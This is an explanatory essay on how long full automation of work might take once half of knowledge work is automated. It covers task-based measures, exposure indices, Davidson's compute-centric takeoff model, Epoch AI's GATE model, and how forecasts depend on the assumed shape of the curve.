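# How long full automation of work might take once half of knowledge work is automated

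## What "half" and "full" automation mean

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Factories and farms have mostly automated physical labour, while offices for a long time automated work that follows fixed rules, such as calculating a payroll. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can now operate ordinary software, extend automation to knowledge work in general. Knowledge work is work that a person could in principle do at a computer, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or answering a customer's complaint.

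Once half of knowledge work is automated, the time it takes to automate the other half, and then physical work, is the time people have to adjust. Displaced workers have to find other occupations, and retraining a software engineer as an electrician takes more than a month. Firms have to reorganise around the people who remain, and governments have to rethink taxes and benefits that depend on wages. If the transition took twenty years, much of this adjustment would happen almost unnoticed as older workers retired and young people trained for different jobs, but very little of it could happen that way in two years. Published estimates of the interval differ a great deal, partly because they measure it between different events.

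### Tasks, and what it takes to automate one

Economists usually study automation task by task. In its review of attempts to predict automation, the research institute Epoch AI gives the standard definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or performing a calculation. The usual catalogue of tasks is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. The version used in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a task from its instances. Contract review is a task and each contract under review is an instance, so AI can take over some instances while people handle the rest.

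A task is *automatable* when AI could do it as well as a competent person at no higher cost, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. The definition includes cost because cost affects what companies automate. Nissan, for example, has used many industrial robots in its Japanese car plants and far fewer in its Indian ones, because labour in India is cheaper. The automatable share of work therefore depends on wages and the price of computing as well as on what AI can do.

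A task is *automated* when machines do it instead of people. Some definitions fall between AI being able to do a task and AI actually doing it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflow and could finish them within a year by making them a priority. For Davidson, AI only has to be capable enough to perform a task, but automating it also requires enough chips to run a copy for every person whose work the AI replaces. If data centres could run only a thousand copies of an excellent AI lawyer, AI could perform legal work but not automate it.

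The most common statistic in this field, *exposure*, measures something weaker than any of these. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) examines the most cited ratings, which a team led by OpenAI researchers first published in 2023. They count a task as exposed if a language-model tool would at least halve the time a worker needs for it without loss of quality, so the measure still assumes a worker. Some of the time savings also depend on software that nobody has built yet, and researchers must judge how much weight to give those tasks. Mouchel and colleagues rated the tasks again with seven newer models and counted the US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5. Under one version of their index, the count is 8.6 million if tasks that depend on unbuilt software get no weight and 45.0 million if they get full weight. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring current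 technology to offer sufficient quality, reliability and "effective cost", and it separates partial from extensive exposure. But even extensive exposure requires only that technology can take over a large share of the task. A finding that half of all jobs are exposed is therefore poor evidence that half of the work can be automated.

### One economy, several halves

If AI can do 50% of knowledge work, and firms and workers use it for 40% of that, then AI is used for 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% of knowledge work. If a person still does the work in a quarter of those cases, with AI as an assistant, the automated share is 15%.

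Automation can also be measured as a share of all work instead of knowledge work alone. Korinek and colleagues put 62.4% of US employment in cognitive occupations, which they define as management, professional, sales and office jobs. If we use that figure as knowledge work's share of all work, six different numbers can describe how automated the same economy is.

| | Share of knowledge work | Share of all work |
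|---|---|---|
| AI could do it | 50% | 31% |
| People or firms use AI for it | 20% | 12% |
| Machines do it without a person | 15% | 9% |

These percentages are close to a middle scenario for 2030 from the same economists. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes it as one in which AI can do half of all knowledge work, but most knowledge work tasks are still done without it. Automation in such an economy is at the halfway point if measured by what AI can do, but has barely begun if measured by how much AI is used.

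Even the base is less certain than it looks in the table, because it depends on how cognitive work is defined. A count by occupation includes a surgeon's operations but leaves out the invoices a plumber writes. Davidson classifies tasks instead, and his definition is broader. He counts anything the human brain does as cognitive, including a plumber's visual judgement of a pipe. AI could therefore do everything a person does at a computer without doing "all cognitive tasks" in his sense.

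The interval can start when half of knowledge work is automatable or when half of it is automated, and it can end at any of four points. The table shows what has to happen in each interval.

| End point | Start: half of knowledge work automatable | Start: half of knowledge work automated |
|---|---|---|
| All knowledge work automatable | Developers extend AI to the harder half | The same, less the progress they made while firms were catching up |
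| All knowledge work automated | Developers extend AI to the harder half, and firms put it to work everywhere, with enough chips to run it | Firms extend use from half to all, as far as AI allows |
| All work automatable | Robots also become able to do physical tasks at competitive cost | The same, less the progress already made |
| All work automated | Manufacturers also build the robots, and firms install them | The same, with half of knowledge work already behind |

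The choice of cell can matter more than any assumption about technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do half of knowledge work in year 0 and all of it in year 5, and that firms always need eight years to put a new capability to use. Half of knowledge work is then automated in year 8 and all of it in year 13. Going from half automatable to all automatable takes five years, and going from half automatable to all automated takes thirteen. The gap from half automated to all automatable is minus three years, because AI could already do everything three years before firms had automated half. An observer in year 8 would be wrong to assume that AI couldn't do the remaining half.

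Every cell also assumes that its end point exists. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) distinguishes the share of tasks that can be automated from the fraction of those that firms do automate, and permanently caps the first at somewhere between 40% and 80% of all tasks. It attributes the cap to physical manipulation, social and emotional judgement, novel creativity, and laws that require a person. Korinek and colleagues, by contrast, allow AI to reach all cognitive work in the long run. The cap is hard to defend as permanent because it rests partly on the 2023 exposure ratings, which describe how much the language-model tools of that time could speed up a worker. Laws are a different kind of obstacle, because a rule that a human judge must sign the verdict stops anyone from automating a task that is still automatable.

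### Which half: hours, wages or number of tasks

Whether a set of tasks makes up half of knowledge work depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose an office employs a clerk, who earns $20 an hour and has six tasks, and a lawyer, who earns $80 an hour and has four. Both work 40 hours a week. If AI can do all of the clerk's work and none of the lawyer's, it can do 60% of the office's tasks, 50% of its hours and 20% of its work weighted by wages. If AI can do all of the lawyer's work and none of the clerk's, the figures are 40%, 50% and 80%.

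Researchers use all of these weights. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) takes the plain average over an occupation's O\*NET tasks, so a task done once a year counts as much as one done all day. On that measure, exposure ranges from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computer and mathematical occupations. Mouchel and colleagues weight tasks by time, which they estimate from surveys that asked workers how often they do each task. Korinek and colleagues use each task's share of all labour payments in 2024, and Davidson uses economic value in 2020.

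Unless stated otherwise, a *task share* here is a share of wages in a fixed base year. Wages are the closest measure of what work is worth to those who pay for it. They are only a rough guide within a job, because employers pay for the whole job rather than for each task, so an hour of a lawyer's filing counts as much as an hour of her argument in court.

The choice between wages and headcount also affects when the halfway point arrives. AI will probably reach half of all work by wages before it reaches half by headcount, assuming that better-paid work is also easier to automate, as exposure ratings suggest. In the 2023 ratings, exposure averages 0.498 among the best-paid fifth of US workers and 0.177 among the worst-paid fifth, according to Mouchel and colleagues. For a similar reason, the 62.4% headcount share above probably understates cognitive jobs' share of wages. The two measures coincide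 in the model of Korinek and colleagues because everyone starts on the same wage.

### The basket moves

Measuring automation against a fixed list of tasks from a base year gives 100% a clear meaning, but the tasks people do change after that year. Anthropic notes that no nurse monitored patients remotely thirty years ago. Nurses may soon spend part of the day checking how well an AI sorts incoming patients.

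Korinek and colleagues express this as a ratio, the amount of new work for people per unit of work automated, and cite an earlier estimate of 0.5 by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. At that ratio, if machines take over 50 of 100 equally weighted tasks, 25 new tasks appear for people. Machines then do half of the original tasks but only 40% of all current tasks (50 of 125). Machines could eventually do every task that exists today while many people still had work doing new ones. Whether people would still have that work depends on why the new tasks go to them. If AI can do anything a competent person can, it can do most new tasks as soon as they appear, and the ratio drops towards zero.

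Prices move the basket as well. How far depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, buyers raise their relative use of it by σ percent. With σ above one they shift towards the cheap task so strongly that they spend a larger share of their money on it. With σ below one the tasks are complements, like the design of a house and its construction, and spending drifts towards whatever has stayed expensive. In the standard model, which Korinek and colleagues use, the share of spending that goes to task *i* is

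s_i = ω_i × (c_i / P)^(1−σ),

where ω_i is the task's share in the base year, c_i its unit cost relative to that year, and P the general price level.

If machines take over half of the tasks and cut their cost to a quarter, while the cost of the rest stays the same, the split of spending depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.5, the automated half has a weight of 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25 against 0.5 for the human half, so it gets one third of all spending. With σ = 1 it gets half, and with σ = 2 it gets 80%. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 but report estimates both above and below one, so it is uncertain how much the automated share would change, and there is some doubt about whether it would fall or rise. Davidson expects automated tasks to shrink as a fraction of GDP, as in the σ = 0.5 case.

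When tasks are complements, "half of today's tasks" and "half of the tasks of the day" are therefore different thresholds, even if nobody invents a new task. An economist who looked only at current spending would find that machines accounted for one third of it and conclude that the halfway point was still to come, although it had already passed by base-year weights.

### Why jobs outlast their tasks

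A job is a bundle of tasks, and it lasts as long as some task needs a person. AI may chart a patient's vital signs and order the ward's supplies, but it cannot bathe the patient. Epoch AI observes that technology has enormously changed the work of secretaries and software engineers without eliminating either occupation. The same review shows that estimates of automation depend heavily on whether researchers assess whole occupations or individual tasks. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne started from experts' judgments of whether whole occupations could be automated and estimated that roughly half of US employment was at high risk. Later researchers who looked at the tasks within each job produced much lower estimates, including one of 9% across the OECD countries.

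O\*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation. If each task had a 50% chance of being automatable, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are automatable would be about one in a million. At 95% per task the chance is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. In reality, automatable tasks cluster in the same occupations, so some whole jobs become automatable early. But a weaker form of the pattern should still hold, with few whole jobs becoming automatable around the halfway point and a great many close to the end.

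This does not stop the number of people in a job from falling. If AI does half of a nurse's tasks, a hospital can have its nurses spend more time with patients, or it can employ fewer nurses. Firms can also split up the job and give the remaining tasks to someone else. An occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in the statistics, or it can keep them all after machines have taken over half of their former tasks.

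Tasks, like jobs, are made up of smaller parts. Mouchel and colleagues had their models split each task into two to five parts and rate it by the part that takes the most time. In their calibrated index, court reporters score 0.21, compared with 0.96 in the 2023 ratings, and paralegals score 0.86, compared with 0.53. The newer index also used different models and an updated standard, so splitting tasks does not explain the whole change. Still, two careful ratings of the same occupation can fall on opposite sides of one half.

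### A unit for the technical distance

Task shares measure how much work AI can do, but not how much harder the second half is to reach than the first. Researchers often measure that difficulty in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. Better algorithms therefore count as more chips. In Davidson's example, one computing operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

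Effective compute grows through larger budgets, cheaper computing and better algorithms, and the gains multiply. If a developer spends five times as much on a training run, gets twice as much computing per dollar and uses algorithms ten times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 5 × 2 × 10 = 100. Because these factors get large, researchers count them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. This developer has gained two. Davidson measures the distance to full automation from the point where AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, a starting point he calls fairly arbitrary. He rejected 50% as too late because AI might already be transforming the world by then. Orders of magnitude of effective compute measure what goes into an AI system, so the definition doesn't determine how many more tasks AI will be able to perform after the next factor of ten.

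## How much more computing power AI needs to get from half to all tasks

The time it takes to get from AI that can do half of the tasks to AI that can do all of them depends on how much more effective compute that requires and how fast effective compute grows. In the Full Takeoff Model, the economic simulation behind his 2023 report, Davidson assumes that AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. In a typical run, developers achieve that increase in about three years. He does not report the time from 50% to 100% separately, but his central cases imply one to two years. The factor of 10,000 is largely guesswork, and there is even less evidence on where the 50% mark falls within it.

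### The loop

The model repeats the same calculation at each short time step. It starts with the effective compute of the world's largest AI training run, which determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Compute is measured in operations, which are elementary calculations on a chip. In Davidson's best guess, 10^32 operations with the algorithms of 2020 are enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 are enough for all of them. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24, according to his full *Takeoff speeds report*. He based the higher figure on earlier work by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the needs of a transformative AI system by analogy with human brains and evolution. He multiplied her median by ten because AI that can do everything is harder to build than AI that only transforms the economy.

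AI raises output as it takes over more tasks. If it takes over half of all tasks and does each at least as well as people did, the people who did them move to the other half. That half then has twice as many workers, so total output doubles. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − *f*). Output can rise further because copies of an AI system are cheap and can do their tasks in much larger volume, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. With the value Davidson uses for the strength of this limit, even unlimited copies would raise output by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − *f*)³. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight, and automating three quarters by between four and 64.

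The same formula applies to research. AI does a growing share of the work of designing chips and algorithms, and human researchers concentrate on the rest. From historical data, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced about five doublings of operations per dollar. For software, each doubling produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He also assumes research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI might already do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks.

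In the model, investors and governments "wake up" to AI's value once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a ceiling, while total spending on chips doubles about every three years. Faster economic growth adds to both. More money, better chips and better algorithms allow a larger training run, which lets AI do more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

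### Three years, or 3.6

Davidson built up his estimate in stages, and they show how much of the speed comes from AI itself.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI doing part of the work | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2.9 |

In the rough calculation, developers gain one of the four orders of magnitude of computing power by moving more of the world's chips to the largest training run. They gain the other three at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which takes roughly eight years. The full model adds delays that the rough calculation leaves out. Letting AI contribute to research and output then makes the move from half to all tasks about 2.5 times as fast.

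The last step, from five years to 2.9, comes mainly from how Davidson drew the inputs. He picks each run's values at random from ranges he considers plausible, but redraws any set that would imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. That removes many combinations of a large gap and low training requirements, and the median gap falls from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. In some runs, research is also much easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the runs finish in 0.8 years or less, and another tenth take 12.5 years or more.

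Epoch AI programmed the model, ran the simulations and put a version online that lets readers change the inputs (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). The website's technical page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, and a median date for full automation of 2045 instead of 2043. With 10,000 runs, chance would normally move the median by only a percent or two, so it is not a good explanation for the difference. The two sets of results probably come from different versions of the model or its inputs, although the page gives no reason. The difference is small compared with the spread between runs.

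Davidson adjusts the model's output to reach his own estimates. He puts more probability on very short takeoffs, because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and lengthens the rest by about 30% to allow for the time it takes to gather data and put AI to use in research. Assuming that full automation becomes possible by 2100, his probabilities are about 10% for a takeoff of less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. These estimates refer to what AI could readily automate, and he expects actual use in most of the economy to take longer.

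### The second half

Davidson estimates the computing power AI needs to do 20% and 100% of tasks and interpolates between the two. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same share of tasks, it adds 20 percentage points. AI then reaches 50% after 1.5 orders of magnitude, at about 3 × 10^33 operations, and 100% after another 2.5, a factor of about 300. This division and the durations below are simple arithmetic on Davidson's assumptions, not his own figures, and they treat his broad category of cognitive tasks as if it were knowledge work.

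How long a 300-fold increase takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year means multiplying it by 2.5 each year. Actual growth turned out to be much faster, at roughly twelvefold a year by 2024. The largest training runs were using four to five times as much computing power each year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. At that rate, getting from half to all tasks takes 2.3 years, compared with 6.3 years at Davidson's rate.

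Probably only part of the twelvefold increase should count. Researchers measure the efficiency of algorithms on particular benchmarks, and progress towards doing every task in the economy is probably slower. For this reason, Epoch AI assumes in its 2025 model that software efficiency initially doubles every 16 months, although it cites an estimate of eight months for language models in the model's documentation. Davidson used a more cautious doubling time of two and a half years.

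The growth of spending can't last either. Developers' spending on the largest training runs had been multiplying by about 2.5 each year, and at that pace a leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres behind a single generation of models by around 2030. If budgets stopped growing while chips and algorithms improved as before, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year. If AI can do half of knowledge work while budgets are still rising steeply, the rest could therefore follow faster than if AI reaches that point in the 2030s.

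All of these figures leave out the help that AI gives to its own development. A crude way to include it is to let progress speed up by the minimum factor above, 1 / (1 − *f*). Development then runs at twice its original speed when AI can do half of the tasks, four times at three quarters and ten times at 90%. If *T* is the time it would take to go from none of the tasks to all of them at constant speed, the time from a share *a* to all tasks is

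*T* × (1 − *a*)² / 2.

From 20%, this gives 0.32 *T* instead of 0.8 *T*, which is 2.5 times as fast and matches the effect in Davidson's simulations. From 50%, it gives 0.125 *T* instead of 0.5 *T*, which is four times as fast. The second half of the tasks makes up 62.5% of the tasks between 20% and 100%, but takes only 39% of the time. It would therefore take about two years of Davidson's best-guess takeoff of five years, or a little over one year of his median takeoff of 2.9 years.

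| Growth of effective compute before AI helps | Half to all, without help from AI | Half to all, with help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year | 2.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 5-fold a year | 3.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |

The right-hand column is too optimistic as a forecast, particularly in the first row. It is calculated as if AI speeds up every source of growth equally, but much of the twelvefold growth comes from larger budgets, which better research does not automatically increase. The end also seems too quick, with the last tenth of the tasks taking only 4% of the time for the second half, because AI is doing nearly all of the research by then. The second half takes longer if the last tasks are much harder than even spacing allows, or if research slows down because each discovery is harder to find than the one before.

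An unofficial update of Davidson's model from early 2025 ran the simulation with faster growth, about twelvefold a year with some allowance for a later slowdown, and a lower requirement for full automation. It based that requirement on a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. It kept Davidson's distance of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100%, which put full automation at about 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. Together, the changes moved the central date from 2040 to late 2028. Faster growth alone would have moved it to 2034.

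In the scenario that accompanied the update, AI could automate half of AI research by the end of 2027, and all of it, along with the rest of the economy, a year later. But the 2.5% estimate was rough, with a possible range of 1% to 10%, and every later point on the curve depends on it. The update also took the size of the gap from Davidson, so it provides no new evidence on how much harder the last tasks are than the middle ones.

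### Where the four orders of magnitude come from

Nobody has measured how much effective compute AI needs to do a given share of the economy's tasks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson combined several indirect comparisons and rated how much weight each deserves on a scale from one to five.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in difficulty between fields for AI | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
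| AI's progress within one field | About 5 | 3 |
| Some tasks may need training on much longer problems | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The first row is the most relevant. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated how successive GPT language models would score on a range of benchmarks. Depending on the shape of the curve, they would need four to five orders of magnitude more computing power to exceed 90% on the last benchmark than on the first. Davidson reduced this to about three, since newer training methods get more from each increase in computing power, and then added two because paid work is much more varied than language tests. He describes the second adjustment as tentative. His total of about five is close to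 the original extrapolation, but it depends on two adjustments that he chose by judgement.

To gauge progress within one field, he looked at language and Go. He estimated that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. In Go, four to nine doublings of training compute would take a program from intermediate amateur play to the level of the world's best player, which is only one to three orders of magnitude, though Go is a single game.

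The comparison with brains gives lower figures. Studies of people suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 extra IQ points. Making an AI model ten times as large takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, which at that rate would add around 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Training compute rises roughly with the square of model size, so covering that range would take two orders of magnitude more compute. The extrapolation goes far beyond any variation in human brains. It also treats ability as a single scale, although calculators have for decades multiplied seven-digit numbers, which, as Davidson notes, a person with an IQ of 45 can't do.

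He argues that automating only part of a workflow may not help much. For example, an AI system that can write a presentation from a well-formatted plan is of little use if someone has to prepare the plan in exactly the right format. Firms may therefore automate few parts of a job until AI can do nearly all of it. In that case, AI that can *readily* do 20% of tasks would already be close to AI that can do all of them.

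The gap can't be larger than the distance between existing AI and AI that can do everything, which by Davidson's numbers was about 12 orders of magnitude in 2022. It had to be well under 12, because it starts at AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and the AI of that time was far from that. Considering all the evidence, Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He would expect two or three if full automation took only 10^30 operations, and five or six if it took 10^38 or more.

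A wider gap can make the takeoff longer but end it earlier. If the computing power needed for all tasks stays the same, a wider gap means that AI can do 20% of them earlier and so starts speeding up research sooner. The date when AI might become able to do everything is therefore a poor guide to how long the second half will last.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests that Davidson may have underestimated the gap. It compares intellectual work to a landscape, where area represents the value of tasks and altitude represents how hard they are for AI compared with people. Computing power rises like a flood, an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the gap is the difference in altitude between the lowest and highest ground. The amount of computing power AI needs to improve at Go is very little evidence of that difference, because AI has surpassed the best humans in some fields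 before becoming useful in others.

The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combines his evidence. Several of the comparisons give only a minimum size for the gap. If one minimum is two orders of magnitude and another is four, the gap is at least four, and averaging them to three is a mistake. Some of the differences might also add up. A system that learns by trial and error can take 10,000 times as much training as a language model of similar size. If some jobs require such systems, and those jobs vary in difficulty as much as language tasks do, the total could exceed eight orders of magnitude.

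Davidson includes the landscape in the published text and describes some of the evidence as lower bounds, but keeps four as the best guess. The objection about averaging seems logically sound to me, but it applies less to the interval from half to all tasks than to the whole landscape.

Once AI can do half of all tasks, the increase in computing power it needs to do the rest depends on how much more the hardest tasks require than the middle ones. The easiest tasks don't affect that gap, and most of Davidson's evidence has no bearing on it.

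### Objections to the loop

Critics who expect later dates mostly accept that AI, investment and research reinforce one another, but dispute which inputs the model includes. Their main complaint is that it leaves out data. Developers trained language models on text from the web, which now contains more and more AI-written material of uneven quality. Copyright lawsuits could put some of the best sources off limits, and doctors and other well-organised professions could refuse to let AI learn from their work. Davidson accepts that the omission matters, but argues that takeoff could be faster than in his model if data is quick to collect, though it would be slower if collection takes a long time.

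Research may also be harder to speed up than the model assumes. Doubling the number of researchers, human or AI, does not double progress, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Assuming a larger penalty for this delays full automation by about five years, from 2040 to 2045. Davidson ranks the penalty third among the inputs that most affect the length of takeoff, after the training requirement and the gap in computing power between automating half of tasks and all of them.

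Another objection is that automation may raise profits without raising production by nearly as much as the model predicts, because a firm may replace a good worker with a worse but much cheaper AI system. That would leave less money for the next round of investment. Davidson rules this out by assuming that AI takes over a task only when it at least matches what people produced. Critics also argued that language models could not reason abstractly and that more computing power would not change this. Their evidence came from systems built in 2023 or earlier, so it is a weak guide to current ones.

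Some of these problems would delay the halfway point without lengthening the time from there to full automation. By one estimate, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, might set chip production back by 20 months. If it happened before AI could do half of knowledge work, the second half would start later but need not take longer. A shortage of data could make the second half take longer, because the hardest tasks may well be those with the fewest recorded examples.

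In many runs of Davidson's model, software progress accelerates until the curve is almost vertical. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes that this can only happen if the time between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson allows for delays partly by choosing a smaller gap, but the reviewer points out that a fixed delay would change the shape of the curve as well as its length. Davidson expects the delays to be short inside AI companies, which have no customers or regulators to persuade before they use AI for their own research.

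The same reviewer nevertheless thinks takeoff could well be faster than in the model, because new techniques might suddenly make existing systems much more capable and better algorithms may be worth more at larger scale. When developers moved from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that pattern held from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, the gain would be about 150 times as large as a measurement at the smaller scale suggests, though this is a long extrapolation from one change of design. The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it would have predicted the following decade, which would at least show whether the loop runs at roughly the right speed.

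### Investment as a choice: the GATE model

Davidson assumes how fast investment grows after the world recognizes AI's potential. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model instead calculates this rate. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI to make an average household as well off as possible over time. If automation is expected to bring large gains, the planner reduces current consumption and invests more. The AI investment pays for chips, hardware research and software research, which together increase effective compute. AI speeds up research in GATE only by making the world richer, whereas in Davidson's model it also does research tasks.

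The planner must also divide effective compute between training better systems and running existing ones. Training increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Running more copies increases how much work AI does on those tasks, and letting a system reason for longer can make up for less training. By default, running a system with 100 times as much computing power makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training, and the largest shortfall that can be made up this way is about 300-fold. AI can therefore do some of the hardest tasks early. A task that calls for ten times as much training as the largest run so far takes 100 times the usual computing power to run, and that amount falls as training catches up.

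As in the even-spacing calculation above, each order of magnitude of computing power in GATE adds the same share of tasks once automation starts to increase. The model starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, and full automation requires about 3 × 10^36, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude more. The share of tasks automated rises only over the last 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude. Going from half to all tasks takes 3.3 orders of magnitude if the range begins at the 10% of tasks already automated at the start of the simulation, and 3.7 if it begins at 20%, as in the documentation's formula. Both figures are somewhat larger than the 2.5 implied by Davidson's gap. Going from half to all tasks would take a little over three years if computing power grew at a constant twelvefold a year, and eight to nine years if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

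These durations are only a way to compare the distances, because the planner's choices determine the actual path. Several features of GATE slow down the later stages. Algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and progress weakens as they approach that ceiling. Once they are 1,000 times as efficient as in 2025, the same effort brings a quarter of the progress it would without the ceiling. Chips also cost more the faster their stock grows. With the default settings, growth of 10% a year raises the cost per chip by about a third, and growth of 100% a year makes each chip ten times as expensive.

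In one optional version of the model, investors do not know whether AI can ever do every task. In Epoch AI's example, they start by assigning a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it reaches all tasks. When AI passes the halfway mark, they rule out the first possibility and raise their estimate for full automation to 45%, because the model splits the discarded 50% evenly between the other two. (Scaling those two up in proportion would give 40%.) Investment therefore becomes more attractive as the second half begins. By default, investors in the model know from the start that AI will eventually do every task, which makes them invest more aggressively than real investors probably would.

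Epoch AI acknowledges other weaknesses in the model. It presents the results as consequences of the assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and trusts the general patterns more than the numbers. Investment near the start of a simulation can differ greatly from what companies actually spend. Workers whose tasks are automated move to other tasks immediately unless the user turns this off. The model includes physical tasks but no robots, so enough effective compute alone makes a task such as plumbing automatable.

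GATE is also a weak check on Davidson's gap, because the two models share much of their evidence. Both base the requirement for full automation on Cotra's analogies with biology. Epoch AI's estimate of the range of computing power over which automation happens relies partly on Davidson's report and on the 2023 exposure ratings. At the low end of its estimates, Epoch AI supposes that two orders of magnitude would take AI from insignificance to automating half of the economy, and assumes that automating the other half would take two more.

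## Why the last tasks may take longest

The durations calculated so far assume that tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, which nobody has tested on real work. If the hardest tasks are much harder than the middling ones, AI could become able to do half of knowledge work on schedule and then progress much more slowly, and it would be hard to predict the slowdown from the earlier pace. For example, if the share of knowledge work that AI can do rises from 10% to 50% in four years, many curves fit those two points, and they imply very different dates for the rest.

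| How the share rises | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 4 years | 4.9 years |
| Along a logistic (S-shaped) curve | 4 years | 8.4 years |
| By a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year | 11 years | 27 years |
| With the remaining share falling as 1 / (1 + t/τ) | 36 years | 441 years |

All of these figures follow from the first four years:

- The straight line adds 10 percentage points a year, so 40 points take 4 years and 49 points take 4.9.
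- On a logistic curve, the odds (the share AI can do divided by the share it can't) grow by a constant factor each year. They rise ninefold in the first four years, from 1:9 to 1:1. Another ninefold rise, to 9:1 or 90%, takes another four years, and reaching 99:1 takes 4 × ln 99 / ln 9 = 8.4 years.
- If AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, that fraction is about 14%, because the remainder shrinks 1.8-fold, from 90% to 50%, in four years. Shrinking it another fivefold takes 4 × ln 5 / ln 1.8 = 11 years, and fiftyfold takes 4 × ln 50 / ln 1.8 = 27 years.
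- With 1 / (1 + t/τ), where t is time and τ a constant, one divided by the remaining share grows in a straight line. It goes from 1.11 to 2 in four years, or by 0.222 a year. It has to reach 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%, which takes 8 / 0.222 = 36 years and 98 / 0.222 = 441 years.

An observer at the halfway point could hardly tell these curves apart. Two years earlier, the automated share would have been 30%, 25%, 33% or 36%, depending on the curve, and measurements of what AI can do are far too rough to distinguish those figures. Only the straight line reaches 100%, five years after the halfway point. On the other curves, the date of "full" automation depends on how much remaining work one is willing to ignore.

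### Tasks that need their own data

How long the last tasks take to automate depends on what makes them hard. One possible reason is a lack of data. AI learns many jobs from records of people doing them, and some jobs leave few records. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data about itself, whether people or machines do it, and more data on a task makes machines more productive at it. In the model, machines first take over the tasks with plentiful data, and the additional output produces more data. Meanwhile, workers doing the other tasks generate the data that eventually lets machines replace them.

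One might expect this loop to speed up until no human tasks are left. But if the stock of capital (machines, including computer chips) stays fixed and tasks are not too easy to substitute for one another, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls only in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η)),

where η, a number between zero and one, measures the returns to data. When the data on a task doubles, machines become 2^η times as productive at it. That is a gain of 15% if η is 0.2 and 41% if η is 0.5.

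The formula follows from the fact that human and machine tasks cost the same at the border between them, so firms buy about equal amounts of each. As machines produce more per task, workers have to concentrate on fewer tasks to match them. Shrinking the human share of tasks tenfold therefore requires machines about ten times as productive. With η = 0.5, that takes 100 times as much data. But machines ten times as productive also generate data ten times as fast, so it takes only about ten times as long. With η = 0.2, it takes 100,000 times as much data and about 10,000 times as long.

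If the economy follows this kind of curve from 10% onwards, and again takes four years to get from 10% to 50%, the remaining time depends almost entirely on η.

| Returns to data (η) | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,800 years | 28 million years |
| 0.5 | 36 years | 441 years |
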